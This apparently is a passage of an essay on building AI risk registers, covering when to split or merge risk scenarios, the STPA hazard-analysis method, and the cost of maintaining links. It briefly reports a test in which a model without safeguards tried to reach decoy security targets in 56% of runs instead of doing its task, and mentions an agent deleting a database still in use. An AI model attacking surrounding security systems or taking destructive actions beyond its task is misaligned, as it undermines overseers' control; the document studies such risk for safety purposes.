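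OpenAI's work on Astra is a good example of a necessary split, because misuse and the model's own unauthorised actions fell under one capability threshold but needed separate safeguards. The evidence for each risk also differed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This result is useful evidence about unauthorised actions, but not about whether Astra would help a criminal hack a hospital.

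Under the first rule, a difference in evidence should justify a split only if it is large enough to change a rating or a decision. Any two attacks differ in some piece of evidence, so applying the rule literally would split almost everything. Separate owners are the weakest reason to split, because the developer can assign two scenarios to the same person. It can't remove a difference in controls that way, since account screening doesn't prevent the misuse of stolen weights no matter who owns the scenario.

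Scenarios grouped under these rules can still differ in severity, as large and small attacks on hospitals do, so a merged line should give a probability for each level of harm.

### A precedent in systems safety

Safety engineers have long grouped many causes under a few hazards. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, describes one way to do this, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions. In aviation, one hazard is two aircraft flying too close together, whether the cause is a pilot's mistake, a faulty instrument or a misunderstood instruction.

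The engineers then map who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to take it, leave it out, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. They link every scenario to an unsafe action, every unsafe action to a hazard, and every hazard to a loss. The handbook suggests combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, and warns against confusing a hazard with its causes.

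For the worked case, an analyst might choose three hazards: the model gives an attacker effective help, someone outside the company holds the weights, and an agent damages someone's systems. Hundreds of scenarios could fit under these without adding entries to the top level of the register.

STPA might also have found the payment outage. An analyst who asked when it would be dangerous for an agent to delete a database would soon think of a database that was still in use, with no attacker or misbehaving model involved. STPA can supply the structure of a linked register and some missing scenarios, but not the ratings, because it doesn't estimate probabilities.

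### The costs of linking

The small register above has 18 links for four scenarios, including the two that concern evidence. At the same ratio, a register with 60 scenarios would have 270 links. If each link took five minutes to check, checking them all would take 22.5 hours every quarter. That is manageable for a large developer, though reviewing the ratings would take much longer.

Out-of-date links are a bigger problem. If the developer moves some internal agents to a new system that the monitoring doesn't cover and nobody updates the register, the outside company scenario will still show a working mitigation. An unnecessary link only wastes some time, but a missing link can be as harmful as an out-of-date one, because a new test result won't prompt anyone to review a scenario that should have been linked to it.

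Under the Code, a developer must report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. It could attach similar conditions to individual links, such as "monitoring covers every internal agent". OpenAI has committed to deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and a developer could check its links on a similar schedule.

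The most serious objection is that every total depends on the same scenarios. If the true hospital risk were 6% instead of 3%, the chance of deaths would be 8.3% instead of 5.4%, and the chance of any incident would be 10.2% instead of 7.3%. If entries were rated separately, the owner of the deaths entry might have independently reached a higher figure, and the discrepancy would have alerted people to the error. A linked register lacks this check because its totals are always consistent, even when they are wrong. The people who write the scenarios also gain a great deal of influence, since omitting one lowers every total it would have affected.

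A developer can reduce this danger by occasionally asking people who haven't seen the scenario ratings to estimate the chance of deaths directly. Their estimate shouldn't go into the register as another rating, but if it differs greatly from what the scenario ratings imply, the developer should review the scenarios. With that check, a linked register seems worth the effort for a company with several safety teams and many models.

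A register that links several units is much harder to justify in a small organisation. Suppose a company has 12 employees and six plausible scenarios, and one person oversees all the safeguards. That person already knows which test bears on which scenario, and would spend time maintaining links that nobody else used. The Code similarly lets smaller companies give less detail in their model reports if their size and capacity require it.

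A single table of scenarios would probably serve such a company best, with columns for the capability involved, the harm, the mitigations and the evidence, and a scored row for unlisted causes. Small companies that lack the expertise to estimate the probabilities could start with a short list of capabilities from a larger developer's framework. They would then have to check that the framework's safeguards fit their own product. For example, a company that publishes its model's weights can't rely on screening accounts. The company should consider separate tables when different people become responsible for different mitigations, or when staff have to copy the same test result into so many rows that they begin to miss some.
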